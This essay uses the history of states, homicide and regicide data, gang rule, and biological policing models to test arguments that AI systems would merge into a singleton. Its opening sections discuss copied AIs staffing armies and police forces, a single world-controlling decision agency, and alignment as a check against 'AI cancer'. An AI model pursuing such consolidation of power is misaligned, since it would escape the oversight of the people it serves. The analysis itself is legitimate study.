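# Why internal competition persists in centralized states, and what that suggests about a consolidated AI system

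## What is a monopoly on violence, and why might competition survive it?

A monopoly on violence is a state's successful claim that only it may use physical force in its territory or license others to use it. Rulers built such monopolies over centuries by outlawing private war, taking over taxation from local lords, and setting up courts and police forces. Competition still continued inside their states. Generals overthrew the rulers who had promoted them, ministers gathered followings, officials sold favours, and provinces tried to secede.

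Several authors expect competing AI systems to merge into one, much as single cells once joined to form animals, and some of them expect the merger to end serious conflict among the parts. The history of states is the longest available record of what happens to competition under a central power.

### Weber's definition

The usual wording of this idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the state as a "human community that (successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force ...".

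In Weber's definition, a state *claims* a right, so a burglar's violence does not refute the claim as long as people treat the burglar as a criminal. The claim has to *succeed*, so a government that nobody obeys does not qualify. *Monopoly* means that other institutions and individuals may use force only as far as the state permits, as a nightclub doorman does. Force is *legitimate* when those subject to it accept it as rightful, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or belief in legal rules. Weber defined the state by *physical force* because he thought states could not be identified by their purposes. The claim applies only within a border, so a region that wants to move the border poses a special kind of threat.

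A monopoly on violence settles who may use force, but it does not necessarily stop people competing, and Weber did not think it did. In the fuller text of *Politics as a Vocation*, he goes straight on to define politics as striving for a share of power, or for influence over its distribution, "either among states or among groups within a state". Under a monopoly, someone who wants power over others has to get it through the state, which makes the state more worth capturing.

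The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro called the definition "rather skeletal" because it leaves out the state's "internal organs", in a passage Rozov quotes in *The State as a Socio-Evolutionary Response* (2025). Carneiro also pointed out that several Anglo-Saxon kingdoms let people take the law into their own hands for certain offences, yet he still considered them states. Rozov reasonably replies that a monopolist may delegate force if it can also take the authority back. He concedes more to the objection about internal organs. Carneiro's own definition requires a central government with the power to draft men for war or work, collect taxes, and make and enforce laws. Rozov adds a structure of offices that outlasts the people in them and does not depend on kinship.

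The missing organs matter for competition because they consist of people. Later in the lecture, Weber explains that a ruler needs a staff, that material reward and social honour keep the staff loyal, and that fear of losing both is ultimately what binds them to the ruler. Because their loyalty depends on what they receive, somebody else can always win it with a better offer.

### What the state suppresses and what outlasts it

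States have suppressed competition mainly through law, taxation and policing. Law forbids feuds and offers courts instead. Taxation sends the centre money that local lords would have used to pay their own soldiers; Weber describes monarchs expropriating, one by one, everyone who held the means of war, finance or administration in their own right. Policing convinces people that the prohibitions will be enforced. The philosopher Ernest Gellner, whom Rozov also quotes, even identified the state with specialised agencies of this sort, the police and the courts.

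Four forms of competition have survived these instruments. Elite defection happens when people who hold part of the ruler's power turn it against the ruler or withhold it. In Chile in 1973, General Augusto Pinochet and the heads of the other armed services overthrew President Salvador Allende less than three weeks after Allende put Pinochet in command of the army. Factional conflict is a contest between lasting alliances for an organisation's offices and resources. Weber's example is the American spoils system, in which the winning party gave federal jobs to its followers. Corruption is the use of office for private gain. Weber describes how the "boss" of an American party machine took a cut of the salaries of officials he had placed and collected payments from people who wanted to break the law undisturbed. Secession is the withdrawal of a territory to form or join another state, as when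 South Sudan left Sudan in 2011.

Only the last of these challenges the monopoly itself, and even then the breakaway region usually wants a monopoly of its own. Other competitors use the instruments that were supposed to end competition. Pinochet needed no private army because he had the state's, and the party boss relied on public salaries and on the state's power not to enforce the law.

### Major transitions in evolution

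Some biological groups have brought their members into line much more completely than states have. A major transition is an evolutionary event in which formerly independent units become parts of a new, higher-level individual. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) lists the standard examples: genes assembled into chromosomes, ancient microbes merged into the complex cell, single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers. After each transition, the parts share a reproductive fate. A liver cell has no descendants outside the body, so its genes are passed on only when the whole animal reproduces.

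An early clump of cells shows why the definition of a major transition excludes serious internal conflict. Suppose one cell divides faster by taking food from its neighbours. It leaves more descendants within the clump, but the clump does worse against other clumps. As long as cells can gain this way, natural selection favours cheating and the clump does not become a single organism. Selection works mainly on whole groups only once members differ little in how well they reproduce within them. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) therefore treats suppressing these differences as the key ingredient of a major transition. Any mechanism that does this is called repression of competition, and biologists have modelled one version in which group members police each other.

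"Repression" may be too strong a word. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes selection after a transition as favouring the "suppression or channelling of conflict", which leaves room for rivalry that does the group no harm. Repression is also never perfect. Cancer is a line of cells that has gone back to reproducing for itself, and Rainey points to tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that have escaped the original body and now spread from animal to animal as independent lineages.

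Human societies are a halfway case. Prosocial World counts hunter-gatherers as having made a real transition because members of a band join forces to restrain bullies, but it calls the transition incomplete because selection within groups continues. Peter Richerson, a pioneer of the modern study of cultural evolution, calls human groups "crude superorganisms".

### The argument that AI systems would merge into one

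The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes under his first name, gives the most explicit recent version of the argument. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) begins with the advantages of size. An empire that conquers land gains resources, which pay for more troops, which conquer more land. By this reasoning, the Egyptians or the Sumerians should have ended up ruling the world.

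They did not, he argues, because a pharaoh has to delegate. The general he sends out may decide to seize the throne, and the officials who run the new province may keep the taxes. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It is hard to make a delegate serve your aims when his own are different and he knows more than you do. Beren considers this the real limit on the size of empires.

The next premise is that AI removes the limit. An AI could send out a copy of itself, stay in constant contact with it and read its internal states directly. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made much of this argument earlier for emulations, meaning software that reproduces a particular human brain. A single saved emulation whose loyalty had been tested could be copied billions of times to staff a uniform army, bureaucracy and police force. Fresh copies would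 replace the old ones after a short period of work, before their views could drift. Shulman also argued that such groups would spread, because if copying drives wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for the hardware they all need to exist.

Beren argues that once minds can coordinate without overhead, they would combine into larger minds, as cells combined into bodies, and that at some point joining would benefit a mind more than staying out. Beren thinks it very possible that this process ends in a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) extrapolated from human history, which moved from bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and thought it more likely than not that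 a singleton would eventually form.

The step from "larger" to "only one" is the shakiest, and Beren (2026) goes back over it in an essay of September that he labels wildly speculative. Let π be a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, and let S(π) be its score under selection. If the scores are fixed, the share of each policy after selection is

p(π) = e^{βS(π)} / Z,

where β is the strength of selection and Z makes the shares add up to one. As β grows, the whole population piles up on the best policy. In nature, though, scores depend on who else is around. A predator that does very well thins out its prey and favours prey with better defences, so its success undermines itself. Many species then persist side by side, and stronger selection holds them in balance all the more firmly.

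Competition converges on one winner only if a single trait is an advantage whatever the rivals do. Beren's candidate is general intelligence, since a more intelligent agent might be able to copy any strategy a less intelligent one could use, and have others too. He lists several ways this could fail. Extra intelligence may use more resources than it gains, and general ability may not extend to every specialized skill. Some advantages come from holding a position, so a person who understands exactly how a president won office still cannot give the president's orders. The weaker parties might also form a coalition against the strongest.

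Copying an AI also differs from merging several. Rainey, following earlier work, distinguishes transitions that unite relatives, such as the cells of one body, from those that unite unrelated partners, such as the microbes that formed the complex cell. Sending out copies resembles the union of relatives, and it explains how one AI could grow very large. Rival systems built by different companies would be unrelated partners, and would first have to align their interests. For that case, Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from every party to an agreement, which is much more like an arms-control treaty than like cells forming a body.

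The merged system would contain subagents, which are parts of a larger agent that select actions towards goals of their own. Beren imagines huge numbers of them, as specialised as neurons and liver cells. They would have no resources of their own and no say over their objectives or updates. Strong alignment, meaning reliable control over what an AI system aims at, would serve as internal policing and prevent "a kind of AI cancer". So even in this picture, peace among the parts would come from alignment rather than from unification itself.

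Bostrom's definition of a singleton is much less demanding than the standard for a completed major transition, in which the parts must have little left to gain from each other's losses. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including threats from within, but Bostrom says it need not be monolithic and could contain independent agents with "disparate goals", as a liberal democracy does. A world full of rivalry would qualify if no rival could overthrow the highest authority. An argument that starts from biology and ends with a singleton can switch from one standard to the other without anyone noticing.

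### The plural reading, and states as a test

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same biology. They agree that AI continues the series of major transitions, as Agüera y Arcas had already argued in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence. But they call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy they held together. They expect AI to grow in the same way, "like a city", with agents that split into copies, set up subordinate groups for hard subproblems and dissolve them afterwards. They see conflict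 in such a system as a resource, but one that institutions must contain. On the principle that "power must check power", they want AI systems in one branch of government to audit those in another and in private firms.

They are more confident than their evidence warrants. They cite their own finding that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve hard problems partly by generating debates among different perspectives within a single chain of reasoning. That suggests disagreement is useful for thinking, but it is weak evidence about competition, because the perspectives in such a debate own nothing and lose nothing when they are overruled. The historical examples come mostly from humans, the species in which the transition is least complete, so it is no surprise that they look plural. Specialists can also work together without bargaining, as the cells in a body do.

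The two camps disagree about whether a power at the top can remove the parts' reasons to compete. States offer a test because they have tried to do this. A state claims within its borders much of what Bostrom's singleton would have everywhere, including control over taxation and territory and the means to put down internal challengers. Its rulers have had strong reasons to use those means, often because their lives were at stake. The idea that central power can end competition would gain considerable support if competition faded wherever the centre grew strong. If competition persisted under strong centres too, central power alone would not be enough to end it, and the case for a peaceful merged AI would have to rest on things no ruler has had, such as subordinates who can be copied, read and replaced at will.

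The test is limited because a pharaoh's general has ambitions, relatives and private thoughts, and a copied AI might have none of these. The reasons for each failure therefore matter more than the number of failures. Some failures may come from human nature, but others may come from delegation itself, because whoever is sent to do a job learns things the sender does not know. Failures of the second kind would be much harder for an AI to avoid.

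## How far did law, taxation and policing suppress competition?

Between the fifteenth and the twentieth centuries, homicide in western Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty. Lords gave up private war, and families gave up blood revenge. Kings, who had been in far more danger, also became safer. But historians disagree about how much of this to credit to central power. Armed groups also still govern parts of many cities that have professional bureaucracies and large police forces.

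### Courts in place of feuds

In late fourteenth-century Zurich, the butcher Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher to death in a quarrel. The victim had called the Oechen family villains, so the judges ruled the killing an honourable manslaughter. Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's family and went on to live a respectable life. The criminologist Manuel Eisner considers the case similar to many others in late medieval records (*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, 2003).

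Zurich had courts, but they did not yet try to replace the families' own justice. Where no authority reliably punishes killers, a family that lets an attack pass looks weak and invites another. If it retaliates, the other family has a death of its own to avenge. Even people who dislike fighting therefore benefit from a reputation for answering every insult. A court can break this cycle only if both families expect it to punish the first attacker and anyone who takes revenge on him.

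European rulers built that expectation slowly. At first, families went to court mainly to conclude peace treaties, under which the killer's side paid compensation known as wergild. Between the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges on the Continent took over settlement from the families and aimed to punish killers rather than reconcile the two sides. In Zurich, the struggle over honourable manslaughter lasted from about 1480 to 1530. England had moved earlier because its Norman kings reserved homicide for the royal courts, though the crown could still pardon a killing it thought excusable.

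Nobles were harder to bring to court, since a knight with a castle could ignore a town judge. In 1495, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire outlawed feuds altogether and set up a central court to hear the disputes. The knight Götz von Berlichingen was still waging feuds against Nuremberg and Mainz about twenty years later.

People also pursued rivalries over honour and money in court. Insults made up a large class of the cases that medieval and early modern judges heard, and they often ended in severe fines. Settling disputes this way was much less harmful than violence, but it depended on a ruler who could enforce judgments even against a man with his own soldiers, and enforcement cost money.

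### Taxation and the settled ruler

The German sociologist Norbert Elias explained in *The Civilizing Process* (1939) how control of taxes and control of force reinforce each other. A lord who can tax can pay soldiers, who collect his taxes and stop his neighbours from collecting theirs. This gives him more revenue and so more soldiers. When many lords start with roughly equal strength, even one who only wants to keep his lands has to expand, because a neighbour who absorbs a third lord's lands will soon be strong enough to absorb his too, and this competition tends to continue until only one lord is left.

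A king's control over his followers also depended on how he paid them. Granting them land gave away part of his own power and made them independent of him, but he could stop paying them money. In France in 1439, Charles VII reserved the raising of troops to the crown and forbade lords to levy a direct tax, the taille, for themselves. Within a few years, royal taxes funded a standing cavalry.

Elias thought that after a king had secured his monopoly, the people who helped him run it still competed over what it yielded. French nobles who had once fought over castles now sought offices, pensions and rank at court. Elias also thought that a king was strongest when the nobility and the wealthy townsmen were too evenly matched to unite against him, which gave the king a reason to keep their rivalry going.

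In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers raised taxes largely to fight rivals abroad, and that they had to disarm rivals at home to collect those taxes. Rulers offered protection to the subjects who paid. Tilly compared them to racketeers because they had often created the danger themselves.

Why would a racketeer govern tolerably? The economist Mancur Olson offered an answer in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He contrasted a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and robs it every year in the form of taxes. Suppose a village would harvest 100 sacks of grain if it could keep them all, and every percentage point of tax discourages the planting of one sack. At a tax rate of t, the harvest is 100(1 − t) and the bandit collects

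R(t) = 100t(1 − t).

In a hypothetical village ruled by a bandit, a tax of 20 per cent leaves a harvest of 80 sacks and brings him 16. A tax of 50 per cent cuts the harvest to 50 sacks but brings him 25, the most he can get. At 80 per cent he gets only 16 again, and at 100 per cent nobody plants anything. He can also gain by paying for protection. If he spends 5 sacks on guards who keep other bandits away, and the villagers then grow 20 more sacks, he collects 10 of them at the 50 per cent rate, a net gain of 5.

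All of this assumes that the ruler expects to be in power next year. With 50 sacks in the barns, he can take his usual 25, or he can take everything, after which the village will never plant for him again. Let p be his chance of staying in power from one year to the next. If he takes 25 sacks a year, his expected total is 25 + 25p + 25p² + ... = 25/(1 − p), which is more than 50 only if p is greater than one half. A ruler who thinks he will probably lose power within the year therefore gets more by taking everything, and Olson expected insecure autocrats to do this.

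Some modern evidence supports the theory. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra in eastern Congo, where roving warlords settled down and supplied security and justice once mines offered large, easily taxed revenues.

In Olson's account, a bandit who rules a territory suppresses other bandits because they take what he could have taxed. He has no such motive to suppress rivalries that don't reduce the harvest, such as two courtiers competing for an office. He does have a motive to stop his own tax collectors from stealing, but he still needs a way to find out which ones are doing it.

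### The long fall in homicide

In 1278, travelling royal judges recorded 145 killings in London since their last visit twenty-five years before. That makes about six a year. If some 40,000 people lived in the city, the homicide rate was around 15 per 100,000. Historians have calculated hundreds of medieval and early modern rates in this way, and Eisner collected about 390 of them from more than ninety studies. Most rest on court records. Others rest on coroners' inquests or on lists of people whom a town had banished for killing. For recent centuries he used national statistics. His averages for Europe are:

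| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people per year | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 | 76 |
| 15th century | 41 | 25 |
| 16th century | 19 | 76 |
| 17th century | 11 | 107 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 65 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | mostly national statistics |
| 20th century | 1.4 | national statistics |

England and the Low Countries became less violent first, followed by Sweden, where violence fell steeply from about 1620. In Italy, homicide did not drop sharply until the mid-nineteenth century.

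The medieval figures are much less reliable than the later ones. Carl Hammer's estimate for Oxford in the 1340s, about 110 per 100,000, rests on four years of records from a town of some 6,000 people, or six or seven deaths a year. Hammer left out two years with fewer recorded killings because he thought their records were incomplete. Historians who expect records to miss killings will tend to trust high counts and discard low ones, which exaggerates the later fall. England has no usable records between the late fourteenth and the mid-sixteenth centuries, and an apparent collapse in German homicide after 1400 probably reflects a switch from banishment lists to trial records. The chart in Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) hides some of this uncertainty by plotting each early estimate at the midpoint of the years it covers.

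Other errors make early violence look lower than it was. In Amsterdam, perhaps only a tenth of killings brought a suspect to court, so early trial records may miss most of the violence. Better medicine cannot explain much of the fall, most of which came before doctors could do much for the wounded. About 37 per cent of homicide victims in seventeenth-century Castile died at once. Even if modern surgeons could have saved all the others, a fifteenth-century rate of 41 would come down only to about 15, still ten times the twentieth-century average. The rate clearly fell a long way from the seventeenth century onwards, although its exact medieval level is uncertain.

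Policing explains less of the decline in homicide than one might expect. England's average annual homicide rate fell from 23 per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 2 in the early nineteenth, before London had its Metropolitan Police. Medieval and early modern Italian cities had many police, from one per 800 inhabitants to one per 145, but remained violent. Homicide also declined early in the Low Countries, which were a loose association of largely independent units rather than a centralised state.

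Eisner concludes that the decline in homicide corresponds better to trust in the state than to its power to coerce. People who regard the courts as legitimate have less need to defend their honour violently. He also cites the historian Randolph Roth, who found that the sudden decline of homicide in colonial New England coincided with intense Protestant and racial solidarity among the colonists, who were fighting the region's native inhabitants and the French. It did not follow stronger courts or better policing. If Roth is right, part of the peace came from having common enemies, which a power with no remaining rivals would lack.

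These arguments rest mostly on timing, and they do not prove that coercion was useless. Courts may have had to exist before anyone could trust them. Still, the record contains little evidence that violence falls in proportion to the central state's force.

The change was especially large among the upper classes. Nobles made up about 4 per cent of Venice's population in the fourteenth century but 22 per cent of the people its courts dealt with for assault. By the late seventeenth century, knife fighting in Amsterdam had become a lower-class habit. This fits Elias's account of warriors becoming courtiers, although the figures come from a few scattered studies.

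### Kings

Monarchs had the law, the treasury and the guards on their side, yet they faced a high risk of murder. *Killing Kings* (Eisner, 2011) examined the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22 per cent died violently, counting battles and accidents, and about 15 per cent were murdered. The risk of murder was roughly 1 per cent for each year on the throne. Ordinary Europeans faced about a twenty-fifth of that risk even in the fifteenth century, when their homicide rate was the highest in Eisner's series.

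The most common motive was succession. The University of Cambridge's account of the study describes how the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II was killed in his bedroom in 969 by his wife and his chief general, John Tzimiskes, who then became emperor.

Kings were at first much more likely to be murdered than their subjects. A significant part of the decline in their risk came between the seventh and twelfth centuries, well before the measured fall in ordinary homicide and before the absolute monarchies that Elias thought decisive. After the sixteenth century, power very rarely changed hands through murder. The 1 per cent figure is an average over the whole period, so it understates the danger in the early centuries and overstates it in the later ones.

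Eisner suggests that stronger legal rules about succession made murdering a king less useful. If everyone accepts that the crown passes to the king's son, a general who kills the king does not become king. The doctrine that kings ruled by divine right also made deposing one a sacrilege. Both explanations concern what a killer could hope to gain rather than how well the king was guarded.

*Territorial State Capacity and Elite Violence* (Baten, Keywood and Wamser, 2021) tests the effect of state power more directly. It measures a state's capacity by its ability to hold or expand its territory, and uses regicide as a proxy for elite violence. Elite violence tended to decline as capacity grew, but causation could run either way. Stronger states may protect their kings, and kingdoms whose kings are often murdered are also likely to lose land.

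China's strong administrative tradition did not reliably keep its rulers safe. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that 35.7 per cent of 1,948 rulers between 1046 BCE and 1911 died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings accounted for only 1.4 per cent of these deaths, and relatives and trusted ministers for nearly all the others. The sample covers 448 states, many of them from periods when China was divided, so it does not measure the risk to emperors of a united China. It does show that the danger came mainly from insiders, and modern rulers face much the same danger from coups.

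In the stationary bandit model, a ruler who faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of murder, or even several times that, still has good reason to be patient. But many kings lost their thrones without being killed, so the risk of losing power was higher than the risk of murder.

### Gangs that govern inside working states

Tilly compared early states to racketeers, and some criminal groups now do much of what those states did. In parts of Latin America they punish thieves, settle quarrels between neighbours and charge residents for the service. In *Criminal Governance in Latin America*, Uribe, Lessing and colleagues (2025) estimated how many people this affects. They used the 2020 Latinobarómetro opinion poll, which interviewed 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. Interviewers asked whether criminal or armed groups were present where respondents lived and, if so, what those groups did.

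Fourteen per cent of all respondents said that such groups controlled robbery, improved security or imposed order. If the samples are representative, that means 77 to 101 million people. An alternative estimate, weighted to match census data, is 67 to 90 million. The share was at least 5 per cent in every country and reached 26 per cent in the highest.

The estimate covers everyone who lives alongside gang rule, including some people who are not themselves subject to it. Someone near a corner where dealers forbid robbery, to avoid attracting the police, counts the same as someone in a shantytown under heavily armed control. But Uribe and colleagues think the poll is more likely to understate gang rule than to overstate it. A later survey in Colombia, which used more specific questions, put the national figure at 15 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the 2020 poll.

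The gangs rarely try to overthrow the state or break away from it, and police can usually enter their territory when they choose, though sometimes only with violence. A low murder rate does not prove that the state is in charge. São Paulo went from Brazil's murder capital to one of its safest cities partly because a prison-based gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital, reduced the killing.

Uribe and colleagues found that, in places where criminal groups were present, respondents who reported gang rule had more confidence in their government than those whose gangs did not govern. This does not fit the traditional explanation that gangs govern where the state is weak, which implies that more government should mean less gang rule. However, the survey cannot show causation. Economic development, for instance, might attract both officials and gangs that have something to protect.

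Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, allows a better test. More than 350 small gangs, known as combos, occupy nearly all of its low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. In 1987, the city redrew its districts and gave each one its own police and dispute-resolution headquarters. This left some blocks closer to their headquarters than near-identical blocks across the new border. Over the following decades, the city nearly tripled its police officers per head and increased security spending almost twenty-fold, and the closer blocks received more of the added policing and spending.

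Blattman and colleagues compared such blocks using a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. Residents of blocks that had become 400 metres closer to the state found officials about 12 per cent more accessible, but they also reported 23 per cent more gang rule. The increase seems to have come mainly in neighbourhoods near profitable drug markets, while gangs elsewhere did not appear to respond to the state.

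Gang leaders had already given the researchers a reason. If a combo keeps its streets quiet, the police have fewer reasons to come in, and its drug sales are safer. This protection is worth more when the police are nearer. Leaders also claimed that governing well won them residents' loyalty, but the survey did not support this. In areas with heavy drug dealing, residents considered the gangs less legitimate, even where the gangs governed a great deal.

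The comparison assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the new borders, and the researchers' checks support that assumption. An experiment described in *State-building on the Margin*, by Lessing, Blattman and colleagues, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The city chose 80 neighbourhoods with weak government and, in half of them, increased its non-police street staff tenfold for two years. The staff offered social services and help with disputes. Residents' opinion of the government improved where the government had been stronger to begin with, but not where it had been weakest, mainly because officials there struggled to deliver what they had promised. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that gang rule did not decrease. The programme did not affect the drug trade, so the gangs kept their main reason for governing.

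A greater state presence does drive out armed rivals in some settings. Research on rural insurgencies, which Blattman and colleagues also review, suggests that military action combined with public services has pushed rebels out of villages. Rural rebels may be easier to drive out than drug gangs because they depend less on income from a particular place. A gang with a profitable street corner has more to lose by leaving, so it adapts.

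A government that cuts off a gang's drug profits without removing the gang may take away the gang's reason to treat residents well. In El Salvador, which has almost no retail drug trade, gangs have extorted residents heavily while providing little order or justice.

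## What does theory say happens when a group polices its members?

Evolutionary biologists' theory of policing, developed for groups of genes, cells and insects, explains how members who gain by competing can still evolve to restrain one another. One of its results is directly relevant to states. If police block the gains from competing but there is no penalty for trying, members may compete much harder.

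### Policing among genes and bees

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and chance normally decides which of the two goes into each egg or sperm. Under this lottery, known as fair meiosis, a gene cannot spread at the expense of its counterpart on the other copy, so it can spread only by helping the whole animal have more offspring. The biologist Steven Frank considers fair meiosis perhaps the first biological problem that anyone understood in terms of repressed competition (*Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, 2003).

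Some genes raise their chance of being inherited above the usual 50%, for example by destroying the copies of the chromosome that lack them, and they can spread even when they harm the animal. Most other genes in the same body lose when this happens, so selection favours any that suppress it. Egbert Leigh worked out this logic in the 1970s and compared the result to "a parliament of genes".

The suppression has to continue for as long as new cheats appear. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) describes the P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome of fruit flies. American flies evolved a way to silence it in less than forty years. Biologists discovered it only because males that carried it produced defective offspring with females that lacked it. A genome can therefore appear free of conflict while suppressing one that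 becomes visible only when two populations mix.

Honeybees police each other more openly. A worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers find and eat them. By Frank's measure, a worker's relatedness is 1/2 to the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2n) to other workers' sons, where n is the number of males the queen has mated with. If the queen has mated with one male, the second figure is 3/4, and selection favours letting other workers breed. Honeybee queens mate with many males. With ten, the figure falls to 0.3, and selection favours eating other workers' eggs and sparing the queen's. However, a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's or other workers' sons, so selection favours laying her own eggs as well as eating those of other workers.

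Eating workers' eggs does not necessarily make the colony more productive. Frank points out that it may only transfer reproduction from the workers to the queen. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* distinguishes this relatedness explanation from an efficiency explanation, in which workers who lay eggs harm the whole colony. It argues that biologists had accepted the relatedness explanation while largely ignoring that harm. Any police force may likewise raise what the group produces or only change who receives it.

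### Frank's model

*Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) argued that self-restraint among relatives was not enough to produce complex societies, and that members also had to police one another. Its model tracks two traits, how hard members compete and how much they invest in stopping others from competing.

Suppose a hundred unrelated herders share a pasture, and each can try to graze more than his fair share. In the 2003 version of the model, a herder's fitness is

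w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄].

Fitness means reproductive success, but for the herders, income is easier to think about. The letter a stands for the herder's investment in policing, and z for the effort he puts into taking more than his share. A bar over a letter means the group average.

A group member's vigour is 1 − ca − dz, which falls by c for each unit of policing (a) and by d for each unit of competitive effort (z).

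Police ensure that the herders divide a fraction ā of the pasture's yield equally. The herders compete for the rest, and one who tries twice as hard as the average gets twice the average amount of it. A herder's total share, as a multiple of the average share, is therefore ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄, where z is his competitive effort and z̄ is the group's average.

The group's success is 1 − (1 − ā)z̄. Overgrazing (z̄) damages the pasture for everyone, but only to the extent that policing (ā) fails to stop it.

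The model also includes relatedness, r, which measures how closely a member's traits match the average of his group. In a group of clones, r is 1. In a group of n strangers, it is 1/n because each member is part of his own group, so for the hundred herders r = 0.01.

### When policing can spread

With no policing and no cost of effort, the equation shrinks to

w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄).

Let everyone make the same effort z, and let one herder increase his by a tiny amount e. The group average goes up by re. His share grows by the proportion (1 − r)e/z, while the group's success falls by the proportion re/(1 − z). Effort stops rising when the gain and the loss are equal:

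(1 − r)/z = r/(1 − z), and so z = 1 − r.

Clones therefore do not compete at all. The hundred herders settle at an effort of 0.99, which leaves the pasture producing 1 per cent of what it could.

Now let one herder in this ruined pasture begin policing by a tiny amount e. He gives up ce of his vigour. Average policing rises by re, which saves re(1 − r) of the pasture's yield. The yield was only r to begin with, so it grows by the proportion (1 − r)e. His share stays the same because his competitive effort is average. Policing pays if the growth in yield exceeds its cost, which means

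r < 1 − c.

If c is 0.25, for example, policing can spread in any group whose relatedness is below 0.75. Surprisingly, this means that strangers start policing more readily than close relatives do. Relatives already restrain themselves, so policing adds little. Strangers do so badly without policing that a small improvement outweighs a large sacrifice.

### Blocking the gains can increase the effort

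This table shows how competition changes when policing is free (c = 0) and fixed at a given level, and the herders adjust their effort in response. The figures are calculated from Frank's equation with r = 0.01, not measured.

| Policing (a) | Cost of effort (d) | Effort (z) | Group success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 49.7 | 0.50 |
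| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

When effort is free, police who block nine tenths of it achieve very little. The herders try about nine times as hard, so the overgrazing that gets past the police falls only from 0.99 to 0.91. Even police who block 99 per cent save only half of the pasture's yield. The general formula, for d = 0, is

z = (1 − r)/(1 − a(1 − r)).

The herders try harder because police remove a restraint as well as the gains from extra grazing. In the ruined pasture, a little more grazing destroyed a large part of what was left, which held each herder back slightly. In a protected pasture, the same extra grazing does proportionally little harm, and police block most of it anyway. Because trying harder has no downside, each herder keeps raising his effort to keep up with the others.

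The result changes if competing also brings a small loss to the member who does it. When that loss is d = 0.1, the same policing lowers effort to 0.89 and raises the group's success to 0.91. Without policing, the loss has almost no effect, as the second row shows, because members still gain far more from competing than they lose. Policing makes most competitive effort useless, so members who make that effort end up worse off.

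A state that catches a rule-breaker can cancel the gain or punish the attempt. Suppose a company wins a road contract with a bribe and the government finds out. If the government only cancels the contract, the company has lost little and may as well try again. The threat of a heavy fine, or of prison for the director, makes each attempt risky.

Frank compares competitors under heavy policing to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. In the example, herders adapted to 90 per cent policing would destroy the pasture at once if the police disappeared, because an effort of 1 is already enough to cut its yield to zero.

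When policing can evolve too, an individual's direct loss of fitness from competing also reduces the amount of policing a group needs. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, solved this case numerically and often found intermediate levels of both competition and policing. In the 1995 version, where competing carried no such loss, policing that had begun to spread kept rising towards complete control.

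### Doubts about policing among strangers

In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) found that less related groups can evolve more policing, but only because their members compete more. They modelled the genes behind both traits in families of full and half siblings. For a given amount of competition, closer relatedness made selection for policing stronger, as it does for altruism. They also found stable mixtures of police and civilians. Evolution could move such a group towards Frank's predicted end point, but so slowly that few species would survive long enough to reach it.

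A more damaging criticism is that Frank's equation understates what a herder loses by policing when the pasture is ruined. It has him give up a fraction of what he would otherwise have had, which in a ruined pasture is almost nothing. El Mouden, West and Gardner, in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, removed this effect and found that selection then favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. They also dropped the assumption that policing repairs all the damage from selfishness, and full policing no longer evolved.

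A simplified calculation shows why the discount matters. One unit of policing raises the group's success by r(1 − r). If that unit takes a fixed 0.1 from the member who provides it, rather than a tenth of what the member has, the gain exceeds the loss only when r is between about 0.11 and 0.89. For the hundred herders the gain is 0.0099, about a tenth of the loss. In a country of ten million strangers the gain would be far too small to notice. If this criticism is right, members of a large population will not police it through private effort, and someone has to organise and pay for the policing.

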